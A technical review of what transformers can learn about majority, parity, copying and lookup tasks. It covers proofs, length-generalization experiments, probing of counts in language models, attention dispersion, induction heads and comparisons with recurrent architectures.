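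The idea behind the proof is that the gradients for different groups of voters are almost identical, so they don't reveal the right group. Chen and colleagues adapted it from a proof about parity, where it works because the parities of two different groups of bits agree on exactly half of all strings. Their proof treats majorities as if they did too, but the majority of bits 1, 2 and 3 agrees with the majority of bits 1, 2 and 4 on three quarters of all strings.

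The theorem also has a simple counterexample. Suppose the hidden majority is taken over half the bits. For large d, the majority of all the bits then matches it about 75 percent of the time. An untrained model can output +0.5 or -0.5 according to the majority of all the bits. Its squared error is 0.25 when the sign is right and 2.25 when it is wrong, so its mean squared error is about 0.75, well below the claimed limit.

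The oracle defined by Chen and colleagues is also a problem. It returns the average instead of the true gradient whenever the two are far apart, which hides exactly the gradients that carry information about the voters. Ordinary training does not replace gradients this way.

Counting how often each bit agrees with the label can identify the voting bits. With 11 voting bits, each one agrees with the label on about 62 percent of strings, while every other bit agrees on 50 percent. Over 1,000 examples, these percentages typically vary by only about 1.6 points, so the difference is easy to detect. Counting doesn't work for parity over two or more bits, because each bit agrees with the label exactly half the time. Hidden majority also has low average sensitivity, because the non-voting bits never affect the label. With 11 voting bits, the average sensitivity is 2.7 for any string length.

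*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single attention layer can learn AND and OR when training provides more information than the final label. An appendix extends the method to majority. The layer's weights depend only on position. The number of voters is even, and training divides them into pairs. Besides the final label, the learner receives the average of the two bits in each pair, which is +1, 0 or -1. Hu and colleagues call this version a local majority problem and note that it is not equivalent to the general majority problem.

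One gradient step is enough:

1. All attention weights start at zero, and the layer has a separate set of weights for each pair. Each set therefore begins by averaging all d bits.
2. A bit in the pair has a correlation of one half with the pair's label, and every other bit has a correlation of about zero. The first gradient therefore points to the right two bits.
3. A single large step gives each of these two bits about half the attention and leaves almost none for the rest.
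4. Doubling and rounding the attention weights gives 1 for each voter and 0 for every other bit. The model can then add up the votes.

The theorem's final formula sets this sum equal to the majority, but the model still has to take the sign of the sum. For example, votes of +1, +1, +1 and -1 add up to 2, while the majority is +1. This omission is easy to fix. The more important limitation is that the pair labels reveal which inputs vote, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are seldom available in practice.

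These results concern different problems:

| Task | Must training find the voters? | Information for the learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | No, every bit votes | Final labels | Small transformers learn it |
| Hidden majority, Chen and colleagues | Yes | Final labels, with gradients from the oracle | Claimed to be impossible, but the proof fails |
| Hidden majority, Hu and colleagues | Yes | A label for each pair of voters | One gradient step finds the voters |

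A corrected version of the theorem by Chen and colleagues would still be compatible with the other two results. One concerns plain majority, where only one group of voters is possible, so training does not have to identify the group from the gradients. The other, by Hu and colleagues, uses labels that the theorem excludes.

It remains unclear how well ordinary transformers learn a hidden majority from final labels when the majority is taken over half the input bits. The evidence for smaller groups is encouraging. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learn AND, OR and parity over a fixed set of hidden positions, though they didn't test majority. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) includes hidden majorities among its tasks, and Hahn and Rofin cite its experiments as evidence that transformers learn functions of a few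 hidden bits well.

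## Majority at longer lengths and in pretrained language models

A transformer trained on short strings can get every one of them right with a cutoff slightly off one half, but fail on longer strings. To measure how precise the weights must be, Zhu and Chiang calculate, for each input length n, the fraction of all weight settings that give the right answer on every string of that length. If this fraction shrinks quickly as n grows, weights that work on short strings are unlikely to work on long ones.

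To make the fraction well defined, they restrict each weight to the range from -B to B for some fixed B. They call this fraction the *normalized exact-solution volume*, and it equals the probability that weights drawn at random from this range solve the task. A setting of the weights counts as a solution only if it gives the right answer on all 2ⁿ strings.

The model has one attention layer with one head, followed by a feed-forward layer with h hidden units. It has no skip connections or layer normalization, and it multiplies all attention scores by log n. For majority, the model uses the same fixed query for every string. With eight hidden units, the majority model has only 60 weights.

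### Why the room for error shrinks

Without positional encoding, the majority model cannot distinguish strings that have the same number of 1s, so the 2ⁿ strings reduce to n + 1 cases. If each 1 receives Γ times as much attention as each 0, a string with t ones gives its 1s a combined attention weight of

tΓ / (n - t + tΓ)

The feed-forward layer has to put its cutoff between the values for the two central counts, (n - 1)/2 and (n + 1)/2. The size of the target follows in three steps:

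1. Under uniform attention, Γ is 1 and the two central values are 1/n apart. At length 51 they are 0.490 and 0.510, and at length 511 they are 0.499 and 0.501.
2. The last bias in the network sets the cutoff. It must fall in an interval whose width is proportional to this gap, so only about 1/n of its possible values work.
3. Unequal attention makes the gap smaller. Because the model multiplies scores by log n, a score difference of X between 1s and 0s turns into Γ = nˣ. With X = 0.5, the gap at length 1001 is about eight times smaller than under uniform attention. Keeping the gap near 1/n requires an X within about 1/log n of zero.

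Multiplying the two conditions gives a share of exact solutions that shrinks like 1/(n log n). Uniform attention gives the widest gap here because the model has only one query. In Elimadi's model, which averaged the outputs of all positions, mild clustering gave a wider gap than uniform attention.

The answer to parity flips each time the number of 1s goes up by one, but each hidden unit can bend the output only once. With h hidden units, no weights can compute parity once the input length n exceeds h + 1, so eight units fail from length 10 onward.

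By contrast, the share of exact solutions for FIRST, the task of reporting the first bit, does not shrink towards zero as length grows. The attention scores only have to fall steeply enough from the first position onward, and a fixed region of weights achieves this at every sufficiently large length.

### Training on 51 bits and testing on 511

Zhu and Chiang trained models from 20 random starting points per task, with fresh random strings at every training step. The strings had up to 51 bits, and those for majority always had an odd number of bits. For each run, they kept the version that did best at length 51, without looking at longer strings, and then tested it on 1,000 strings at each of several lengths up to 511. INDEX is the task of returning the bit at a stated position.

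| Task | Positional encoding | Share of exact solutions | Mean accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | j and j² | Does not shrink | 100% |
| INDEX, modified attention | j and j² | Shrinks like 1/n | 85.1% |
| Majority | None | Shrinks like 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| INDEX | j and j² | Shrinks like 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Majority | sin j and cos j | Shrinks like 1/(n³ log n) | 87.5% |
| Parity | None | Zero for n > h + 1 | Not trained |

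Under these formulas, the share shrinks by a factor of about 16 for plain majority and about 1,000 for unmodified INDEX between lengths 51 and 511. Models whose share shrinks faster are less accurate, except for the majority model with sinusoidal positions. Its share shrinks fastest among the models that can solve their task, but it did at least as well as the model without positions.

The sinusoidal encoding adds two conditions because it lets some positions count for more than others. For the model to be right on every string, these differences must almost cancel, which makes exact solutions rarer by roughly another factor of n². In practice the encoding made little difference. Averaged over all the longer test lengths, models with the encoding did slightly better when trained on up to 11 or 51 bits and slightly worse when trained on up to 21, 31 or 41.

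The mismatch probably arises because the volume requires a correct answer on every string, while the test uses random ones. At length 511, the numbers of 1s and 0s in a random string differ by about 18 on average, and slightly unequal votes seldom reverse a difference that large.

A small error in the cutoff causes more mistakes on longer strings. A cutoff of 0.509 classifies every 51-bit string correctly, but at length 511 it misclassifies strings with 256 to 260 ones, which are about 17 percent of random strings. That is nearly the worst result possible for a fixed cutoff that works perfectly at length 51. The mean over all 20 runs was no better, so some runs probably had another fault.

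The multiplication by log n is one possible explanation. Suppose training leaves a score difference of only 0.02 between 1s and 0s and sets the cutoff to compensate at length 51. At length 511 the difference would be larger, which would shift the effective cutoff by a little over one percentage point and cause errors on about a fifth of random strings. Zhu and Chiang also trained the models they had built for INDEX on majority. Attention weights in these models cannot depend on whether a token is 0 or 1, and their mean accuracy was 92.7 percent, which fits this explanation.

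### How a small error moves the INDEX head

INDEX needs a head that picks out one position, k. A suitable score for position j is -(j - k)², which is highest at j = k. It expands to -j² + 2jk - k², and the last term is the same for every position, so the head can build the score from j, j² and k. Trained weights only approximate it. In Zhu and Chiang's model, position k + Δ scores higher than position k by

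Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ)

Each of the four coefficients is a combination of trained weights. Ideally, δ is negative and the other three are zero, so that the score falls off evenly on both sides of k.

Suppose δ is -1 and χ is 0.0001 instead of zero, with ℓ and φ exactly zero. For k = 50, the peak moves by a quarter of a position, and the head still reads position 50. For k = 500, the peak moves by about 26 positions, so the head reads position 526. To avoid this, χ must be within about 1/n² of zero and ℓ within about 1/n, which together give the share of 1/n³.

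The trained models show the same weakness. Across 100 of them, 20 for each of five training ranges, models with smaller χ and ℓ tended to be more accurate on longer strings. After scaling for the training range, the rank correlations with accuracy were -0.66 for χ and -0.52 for ℓ.

The modification in the table removes the more demanding condition, leaving only the condition of width 1/n, and adds no trainable weights. The error in χ grows with k² because the part of the query that contains k grows without limit and multiplies j². Zhu and Chiang pass this part, v, through the function v/√(1 + |v|²), which keeps its length below 1. They apply the function only in the part of the score where the query multiplies j².

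With the same starting weights and training batches, the modification raised mean accuracy at length 511 from 59.6 to 85.1 percent. Models trained on very short strings, of up to 11 bits, benefited less, improving from 57.2 to 63.4 percent at length 111. The modification also depends on this particular encoding. Zhu and Chiang sketch a version for general transformers but leave testing it to later work.

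### Majority in ordinary small transformers

These one-layer models are much simpler than the transformers people use. Altabaa and colleagues trained more conventional ones, with two to eight layers, skip connections and layer normalization, and also tested pretrained language models. Their comparison of seven theories rests on three tests:

- *Learning at one length.* A transformer with four layers, four heads and a width of 256 trains on inputs of a single size, between 8 and 256, and then answers new inputs of the same size. The number of distinct training examples ranges from 256 to 65,536.
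- *Longer inputs.* A transformer trains on sizes from 8 to 32 and then answers inputs of up to 256. The test covers three model sizes: two layers of width 64, four layers of width 128, and eight layers of width 256. Each size comes with nine positional encodings, which makes 27 configurations.
- *Pretrained language models.* A prompt describes the task, gives three solved examples and adds a new input of size 8 to 128.

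The tests use normalized accuracy, (a - b)/(1 - b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A model needs 90 percent to pass. A configuration passes the first two tests if at least one of five runs from random starting points succeeds. For longer inputs, the same trained model must pass at every tested length. A pass therefore shows that training can find a solution, but it may not do so in most runs.

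Small transformers passed both of Altabaa and colleagues' tests on majority, extending the rule from length 32 to 256. The passing threshold is demanding because the tests use even lengths and label ties as 1. About 5 percent of random 256-bit strings are ties. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would have a normalized accuracy of 89.5 percent and would normally fail.

This result is compatible with the 82.6 percent that Zhu and Chiang report, because their figure is an average over 20 runs of one tiny model, whereas the other test requires only one success in 135 runs. Together, the experiments suggest that training can find a majority rule that holds at much greater lengths, but does not find it reliably.

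The transformer failed to learn parity even at length 8. There are only 256 strings of that length, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times. The transformer could have memorized the answers, but its accuracy on a sample of the training data was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent across the five runs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimization rather than what the transformer can represent. This fits Hahn and Rofin's finding that parity solutions occupy only tiny regions of parameter space.

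The table shows a selection of the tasks:

| Task | Learns at one length | Extends to longer inputs | Language models, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity | No | No | No |
| Parity of two hidden bits | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| INDEX | Yes | Yes, for the first 20 positions | No |
| What followed this symbol last time? | Yes | Yes | No |
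| Balanced brackets, one type, any depth | No | Yes | No |
| Is this edge in the graph? | No | No | Yes |

Two of the passes need qualification. For parity of hidden bits, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each length of 64 or more. In the longer-input version of INDEX, the question is always about one of the first 20 positions, so the head never has to locate a position beyond its training range. This avoids the problem that made Zhu and Chiang's unmodified model fail.

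The graph task shows how much the training signal matters. Small transformers failed when they were trained only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then placed the question before the list of edges and labeled each edge by whether it matched. With these changes, the transformers learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run came close.

### Positional encodings

The bracket task has an odd pair of results, since small transformers failed at one length but passed on longer inputs. The difference comes from the positional encoding. The single-length test used only rotary encoding, while the longer-input test tried nine methods:

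- Two have no explicit encoding, and one of them adds a start token. Both get information about order only from the rule that each position attends to itself and earlier positions.
- Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings.
- Rotary encoding (RoPE) turns the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. YaRN rescales these rotations for longer inputs.
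- T5 bias, Shaw, DeBERTa and ALiBi make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. The first three learn this dependence, and ALiBi subtracts a fixed amount for each step.

On brackets, only the medium-sized model with a start token and no explicit positional encoding reached length 256, out of 27 configurations, and it did so in only one of its five runs. Sinusoidal encoding worked for INDEX, and relative encodings worked for the task of finding what followed a symbol. No encoding worked on every task, and Altabaa and colleagues note that current theory doesn't explain which one will suit a given task.

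For majority, every position should count equally, but position encodings that depend on distance can make the weights unequal. If a head subtracts 0.05 from the attention score for each step back, a bit 200 positions away receives e⁻¹⁰ times the weight of the latest one, or about 1/22,000. Such a head takes a majority of recent bits, which can look correct on short strings and fail on long ones unless other heads have a weaker penalty.

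### Majority in pretrained language models

The language models in the third test were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None wrote out intermediate reasoning in the main test. They had some success with majority on short strings, but none passed at length 128. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result describes these five rather than the best models of late 2026.

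A model can fail this test without guessing. About 7 percent of random 128-bit strings are ties, which count as 1 under the rule in the prompt. A model that got only the ties wrong would score about 85 percent and fail, so a rough sense of which symbol is more common is not enough to pass.

GPT-5 did better with reasoning. At medium reasoning effort, it solved majority and all the other tasks up to length 128 except brackets, binary addition and a version of INDEX that combines three bits. Reasoning lets a model write down partial counts and add them up, which replaces one long count with several short ones.

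The transformer architecture can learn majority, since a small transformer learns it and can apply it at length 256, twice the length at which all five language models failed without reasoning. Rounding is an unlikely cause of their failure, because even the coarse bfloat16 format can distinguish the central fractions at length 128 if a head attends only to the bits of the string. Altabaa and colleagues suggest looking at tokenization, training data, the training procedure and the effects of learning many tasks at once.

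One of the seven theories, BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), does predict that language models will fail at majority. It limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of an input to the later part. Majority exceeds this limit because the later part needs a count from the earlier part, and the number of bits in that count grows with the input. But small transformers learned majority. BAPO also classes parity as easy, since one bit is enough to pass on whether the count so far is odd, but the language models failed at parity. Its predictions matched the language models' results on only 8 of 17 tasks.

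### Counts that do not reach the output

Another possible cause is that a language model computes a count but fails to turn it into an answer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) tested this on open models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B received passages that mention an animal a certain number of times, followed by a question such as how many cats appear.

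Garcia trained *linear probes*, which estimate the count from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal vectors. On held-out prompts, the probes explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the true counts, even at an early layer. Probes trained on shuffled counts explained none. But when Qwen3-8B had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it was right only 13.7 percent of the time, little better than the 11.1 percent expected from guessing.

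The explanation involves the unembedding, which scores each token by comparing the model's final vector with that token's output vector. If the count changes the final vector only in a direction perpendicular to the digits' output vectors, it doesn't affect their scores. The cosine between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. Garcia found cosines of at most 0.032 between the count direction and the digits' output vectors, no higher than random directions would give.

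Garcia attributes this to the training text, where digits mostly appear in dates, lists and other places that require no counting. Further training of the nine digit vectors supports this explanation. Training on counting examples raised their cosine with the count direction from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy to 51.5 percent, while arithmetic examples barely changed the cosine.

Garcia then tried to repair the output in two ways. The first retrained only the output vectors of the nine digits. The second left those vectors unchanged and used LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weight matrices, on the query and value matrices of all 36 layers.

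| Qwen3-8B | Trained numbers | Accuracy when choosing among nine digits | Accuracy in free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| New output vectors for the digits | 36,864 | 60.7% | 0% |
| LoRA on queries and values | 7.67 million | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The digit repair helped only when the test restricted the model's output to the nine digits. In free generation, spaces, line breaks and ordinary words still scored higher than digits, so the model never produced a digit within the allowed length. Even with the restriction, the repair worked much better for small counts. The repaired model was right on 92 percent of prompts with a count of 1 and 31 percent of those with a count of 7.

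LoRA's 83.1 percent comes from five runs that mixed animal counting with letter counting and addition. Three runs on animal counting alone reached between 94.5 and 97.0 percent. When Garcia applied the unembedding to the last layer's vectors before LoRA, the correct digit typically ranked around 56,000th among all tokens. After LoRA, its median rank was first.

These repairs do not establish the cause as firmly as Garcia suggests. In a comparison with one run per method, LoRA on the feed-forward layers reached 96 percent, although the correct digit still ranked only 3,384th by the same measure. LoRA on the query and value matrices reached 63.5 percent. Garcia interprets the feed-forward result as a general gain in capacity. But the model could also have learned a new way to count during LoRA training, in which case the improvement would be weak evidence about the original fault.

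Similarly, the probes show that the count can be recovered, but not that later layers use it. Attention in an early layer may average over the passage, and that average already contains much of the information needed for a count. The probe, rather than the model, may then be computing the final count from the average.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the format of the question. On more varied, natural prompts, the unchanged Qwen3-8B was right 88.7 percent of the time. In chat format, its first token was the correct digit on only 22 percent of prompts, because it tended to start with a marker that opens its reasoning, but its final answers were right 91 percent of the time. Some of the apparent counting errors therefore occur because the model doesn't give a digit immediately.

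Garcia also tested majority directly by asking which of two kinds of animals appears more often in a passage. Qwen3-8B answered 51.4 percent of 136 test prompts correctly, about the rate of guessing. A probe recovered the count of one animal almost perfectly, along a direction nearly perpendicular to the output vectors. When Garcia used the probe's estimate to raise the score of the corresponding answer, accuracy rose to 100 percent. Using random directions instead of the probe's gave about 49 percent.

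This was a single exploratory run, and the steering supplied the answer rather than repairing the model. The run also used short passages instead of 128-bit strings, so the output layer is only a possible explanation for the failures Altabaa and colleagues found. Researchers could test this by training a probe on DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, to estimate the number of 1s in a 128-bit prompt. If the estimates were accurate near ties, the output layer would be the likely problem, but if they were too coarse to separate 63 ones from 64, the count itself would probably be the problem.

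## Copying from the context: selecting one token instead of averaging

A copying head must put nearly all its weight on one position, however many others there are, whereas a majority head does best with equal weight on every position. On a string of 100 different symbols, uniform attention returns a mixture in which each symbol has a share of 0.01, so the mixture doesn't indicate which symbol to copy.

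### The lead a token needs

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so the tokens that a copying head should ignore still add up. Suppose the right token has a score of s and the other n - 1 tokens all have a score of 0. The right token's weight is then

e^s / (e^s + n - 1)

For this to equal 0.9, e^s must be nine times n - 1, so the right token needs a lead of

s = ln(9(n - 1))

That is about 6.8 for n = 100 and 9.1 for n = 1000. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3. The last two columns of the table describe a head whose lead stays at the value that was enough for 100 tokens:

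| Tokens (n) | Lead needed for 90% | Weight if the lead stays at 6.8 | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.47 | about 77 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 0.08 | about 6,200 |

The effective number of positions is e raised to the entropy of the attention weights. Attention spread evenly over that many positions would have the same entropy.

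Ninety percent is a convenient target, but a smaller weight can be enough. At n = 1000, a weight of 47 percent is enough if the other 999 tokens are all different, since each of them has a weight of about 0.05 percent. If they are all the same, their weights add up. A head that should copy a single 1 from among 999 zeros then returns 47 percent 1s and 53 percent 0s, so the answer is 0. In this case the head is again taking a weighted majority, and the answer is 1 only if the 1 has a lead above ln(n - 1), or 6.9.

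### Dispersion and its remedies

Researchers call this spreading of attention over a growing context *dispersion*. Trained weights stay the same at every input length, so if they limit how far one score can exceed another, the right token's attention weight must shrink towards zero as the context grows. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes dispersion as the entropy of softmax attention, divided by log n, approaching 1, the value for uniform attention. For the head in the table, this ratio is 0.17 at n = 100, 0.63 at n = 1,000 and 0.95 at n = 10,000.

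A simple remedy is *log-n scaling*, which multiplies every attention score by ln n. A lead of c then becomes c ln n, so the right token gets n^c times the weight of any other. If c is above 1, the right token's weight approaches 1 as the context grows. With c = 1.5, that weight is 0.91 at n = 100 and 0.97 at n = 1000.

Log-n scaling does not affect exact averaging, because attention scores of zero stay zero. But on long strings it magnifies any small difference between the scores of 1s and 0s, which could cause errors in Zhu and Chiang's majority model.

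Sparse attention instead gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero. Top-k attention keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, so its entropy cannot exceed log k. It suits copying, but like hard attention, it covers too few symbols to find the majority of every long string.

Another sparse method, α-entmax, has no fixed k. It replaces softmax with

weight of token i = max(0, (α - 1)sᵢ - τ)^(1/(α - 1))

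where τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. At α = 1.5, the value that Huang and colleagues use after training, a token that leads all others by 2 gets the entire weight, whether there are ten others or a million.

α-entmax can also average, since equal scores still produce equal weights, but small errors in the scores distort its average much more than softmax's. Take a string with 500 zeros and 500 ones in which the 1s score 0.09 higher. Softmax gives each 1 about 9 percent more weight than each 0, while α-entmax with α = 1.5 gives the 0s no weight. For two equally large groups in a string of length n, the lower-scoring group loses all its weight once the difference in scores exceeds √(8/n), so longer strings need more nearly equal scores.

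Huang and colleagues apply α-entmax to chunks of text rather than single tokens. It selects some of the chunks, and softmax then distributes weight among the tokens inside them. They tested this design, called DashAttention, against full softmax and two top-k methods, NSA and InfLLMv2. The tests come from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, with contexts of about 16,000 tokens. The table gives scores for a model with 8 billion parameters:

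| Attention | Hardest retrieval task | Common words | Frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 96.0 | 49.2 | 78.0 |
| DashAttention | 86.0 | 49.6 | 72.0 |
| InfLLMv2 | 52.0 | 42.4 | 77.3 |
| NSA | 12.0 | 42.8 | 68.7 |

All three sparse methods skip about three quarters of the attention. This hurt retrieval far more than the two word-frequency tasks, perhaps because a quarter of a text usually has much the same frequent words as the whole. The frequency scores also varied without a clear pattern. In the 3-billion-parameter model, DashAttention scored 42.7 on frequent words and full softmax scored 19.3.

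Full softmax did best on the hardest retrieval task, so dispersion does not prevent a model of this size from finding one item among 16,000 tokens. By the formula above, giving one token 90 percent of the weight at that length requires a lead of about 12. Training with sparse attention may still help a model select one token. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with DashAttention and then run with full softmax averaged 86.7 on RULER, compared with 85.3 for the model that used full softmax throughout.

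### Induction heads

A large lead helps only if the right token has it. Often the clue to the right token is the token before it. In K Q R T Q, a model that expects the pattern to repeat should answer R, because R followed Q last time. Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 how two attention heads in different layers can do this:

1. *Mark.* A previous-token head attends one position back. At every position, it adds the preceding token's embedding to the vector already there. The vector at R now contains both R and the information that Q came before it.
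2. *Match.* An *induction head* in a later layer compares the current token, the final Q, with the marks at earlier positions. The mark at R matches, so R gets the highest attention score.
3. *Copy.* The induction head passes on R itself and leaves out the mark. The unembedding then gives R the highest output score.

The copying step depends on the value-output matrix, which can learn to pass on tokens that were answers in training but often fails on unseen symbols.

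A single layer cannot carry out this procedure because the marks must exist before the comparison. Without them, the final Q can match only the earlier Q, so the head would copy Q instead of R.

The same marks also let a model look up the token before a symbol. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, call the head that does this an *anti-induction head*. The final Q attends to the earlier Q and copies the mark there, which is K.

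### How training forms the circuit

In ordinary text, a model can often predict the next token from memory, which makes it hard to tell when it is using an induction head. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task that rules out memory by replacing symbols with random vectors. They construct each example as follows:

1. Draw T context vectors independently from the same Gaussian distribution.
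2. Pick one of them at random, other than the last, as the hidden match.
3. Make a query vector that correlates with the hidden match and with no other context vector. In the easiest version, the correlation is about 0.83.
4. Take the vector after the match, multiply it by a fixed matrix and add a little noise. The result is the target.

The model receives the context and the query and has to output the target. Every example contains new vectors, so there are no pairs to memorize. Only its similarity to the query distinguishes the matching vector from the others.

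Transformers with two or more layers learned the task through the circuit described above. In a typical two-layer run with eight context vectors, the error barely changed at first, then fell sharply between about steps 120 and 200. Over the same steps, first-layer heads began attending to the preceding position, and second-layer heads began attending to the vector after the match. Models with up to 32 layers behaved similarly, but one-layer models never solved the task.

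The circuit also worked on different data. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention and feed-forward layers and retrained only the input and output layers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each example showed two characters with random labels, then repeated one of them, and the model had to give that character's label. The model reached 99 percent accuracy on characters it had not seen in training. A model of the same design trained from scratch did not reach this accuracy in the same number of steps.

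A theorem by Gonon and colleagues describes how the attention scores develop once such training succeeds. They simplify the model so that only the query-key matrix W is trained. The marks are exact, the query equals the hidden match, and the value matrix is already correct. A *margin* is the right token's score minus the score of one other token. With softmax, the error can approach zero only if every margin grows without limit, which requires W to grow without limit too.

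Many different matrices W could achieve this. The theorem shows that gradient descent approaches the direction of the *max-margin solution*, the smallest matrix (measured by the sum of its squared entries) that makes every margin in the training set at least 1. Attention thus moves ever closer to hard attention on the match, whereas in Elimadi's majority model the gap between scores settled near 1.10.

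The margins grow slowly, with the smallest reaching roughly half of ln τ after τ training steps. A tenfold longer context requires a margin larger by 2.3, which takes about 100 times as many steps. If training instead used a cross-entropy loss that directly rewarded attention to the right position, the smallest margin would grow like ln τ, and the same increase would take about ten times as many steps.

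The theorem assumes that the error reaches zero and that certain interactions in the gradient vanish, so it doesn't prove that training will succeed. In some runs, W aligned closely with the max-margin solution. In others, the cosine between them was still between 0.8 and 0.95 when training ended. Gonon and colleagues could not tell whether those runs were converging slowly or had settled on another direction.

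### Models with a fixed memory

Transformers keep a key and a value for every token in the context, so their memory grows with the input. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. State-space models do the same with an update that is mostly linear. Jelassi and colleagues argued in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that this difference in memory makes transformers better at copying.

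A counting argument shows the limit. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, and there are Vⁿ strings of n tokens from a vocabulary of V. If two strings lead to the same state, the model cannot reproduce both. Exact copying of every string therefore requires

b ≥ n log₂ V

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes 15.6 bits, and a memory of one million bits can hold arbitrary strings of at most about 64,000 tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token.

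Gonon and colleagues compared transformers with four other architectures on an easy version of their task. All had about 2.5 to 3.1 million parameters and needed similar amounts of computation per prediction. Because the targets are noisy, no model can get an error below about 0.01. A model that always outputs zero has an error of about 1.

| Architecture | Type | Training steps | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
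| GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs | Transformer | 2,000 | about 0.01 |
| S4 | State-space | 20,000 | about 0.05 |
| H3 | State-space | 20,000 | above 0.1 |
| Hyena | Long convolutions | 20,000 | above 0.1 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 20,000 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

S4 needed more than 12,000 steps to reach an error of 0.05. The Llama 3 design took fewer than 400.

The context had only eight vectors of 16 numbers, or 128 in total, while the GRU had ten layers with 208 numbers each, so lack of memory doesn't explain these results. The other architectures probably had trouble learning to compare a late query with everything before it. H3 and Hyena do well on associative recall, a similar task with discrete symbols and exact matches, so the noisy matches here may be part of the difficulty.

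The optimizer settings may also have favored transformers. Gonon and colleagues chose the learning rate in tests on transformers and used it for every architecture, although they tried wider and deeper versions of the others. The comparison also leaves out newer recurrent designs.

### Why uniform attention cannot look things up

Uniform attention has a similar problem, because it combines the earlier tokens in the same way regardless of the query. Altabaa and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem for a lookup table. The input lists all 2^m possible m-bit keys, each with a value of +1 or -1, and ends with one of the keys as a query. The model must return that key's value.

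One softmax head solves the task with vectors of only m + 2 numbers. The attention score is the dot product of the query and each key, with bits written as +1 and -1, times ½ ln(3m). For m = 6, the table has 64 entries, and the weights at the query are:

- 0.42 on the matching entry
- 0.42 on the query itself, which has a value of 0 and contributes nothing
- 0.16 on the other 63 entries together

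Even if all 63 have the opposite value, the output still has the right sign, with a size of at least 0.26.

The matching key leads its closest competitors by only ln 18, or about 2.9, whereas the formula for 90 percent would require a lead of 6.3 for 64 equally strong entries. The smaller lead is enough because the answer needs only the correct sign, and because most keys differ from the query in several bits, which lowers their scores further.

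A C-RASP program, which can move information between positions only by counting, needs exponentially more resources. Write L for the number of entries, 2^m. The program's counts before the query must distinguish all 2^L ways of filling in the values, because any two of them give different answers to some query. Each count has at most L + 1 possible values, so s counts are enough only if

(L + 1)^s ≥ 2^L

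For m = 20, this requires at least 52,429 counts, while the softmax head needs vectors of 22 numbers. A similar argument shows that in a transformer with uniform attention, D layers and p bits per number, the combined width of the value vectors in each layer must be at least 2^m / (D(p + m)). For m = 20, four layers and 16-bit numbers, that is about 7,300.

C-RASP programs can still simulate fixed-precision transformers, but the theorem shows that the simulation can be exponentially larger than the original.

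Altabaa and colleagues also trained both kinds of transformer on tables with 4 to 64 entries. The softmax models reached 100 percent accuracy in every run. The uniform models' accuracy fell to about 55 percent with 64 entries, even with four layers of width 256. Guessing gives 50 percent. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, since a separate count for each entry would need only 64 of the 256 dimensions. A solution could therefore fit, but training didn't produce one.

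### Repeated tokens and backward copying

An induction head can copy a whole string if every token in it is different, because each token then has only one successor. This method fails when tokens repeat. To copy QRQS, the model must output R after the first Q and S after the second. Both R and S are marked as "preceded by Q", so a simple induction head divides its attention weight between them.

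Veitsman and colleagues studied when this matters, using a version of C-RASP that includes positional information. They followed earlier work that links length generalization on a task to whether a program for that task exists. They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. They also prompted pretrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with strings of 10 to 50 characters.

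| Task | Program exists | Fine-tuned GPT-2 on longer strings | Pretrained models with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the token after a symbol that occurs once | Yes | Perfect | Good |
| Find the token after a symbol's first occurrence | Yes | Perfect | Poor |
| Find the token after a symbol's last occurrence | No | Imperfect | Poor |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Perfect | Good |
| Copy a string with repeats | No | Imperfect | Near perfect |

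The theory matched every result for the fine-tuned model, though Veitsman and colleagues counted only runs that had fully learned the training data. The small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues did find the token after a last occurrence in longer strings. However, they used positional encodings based on distance, which can favor the most recent match, and the pass mark was 90 percent.

The pretrained models deviate from the theory in both directions. They copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, possibly because they match several preceding tokens at once. In QRQS, the pair RQ occurs only once, so matching pairs would distinguish the second Q from the first. Short random strings of letters and digits seldom contain the same pair twice, so this method would rarely fail on them. Longer strings with a small vocabulary repeat pairs more often, which would give it more chances to fail.

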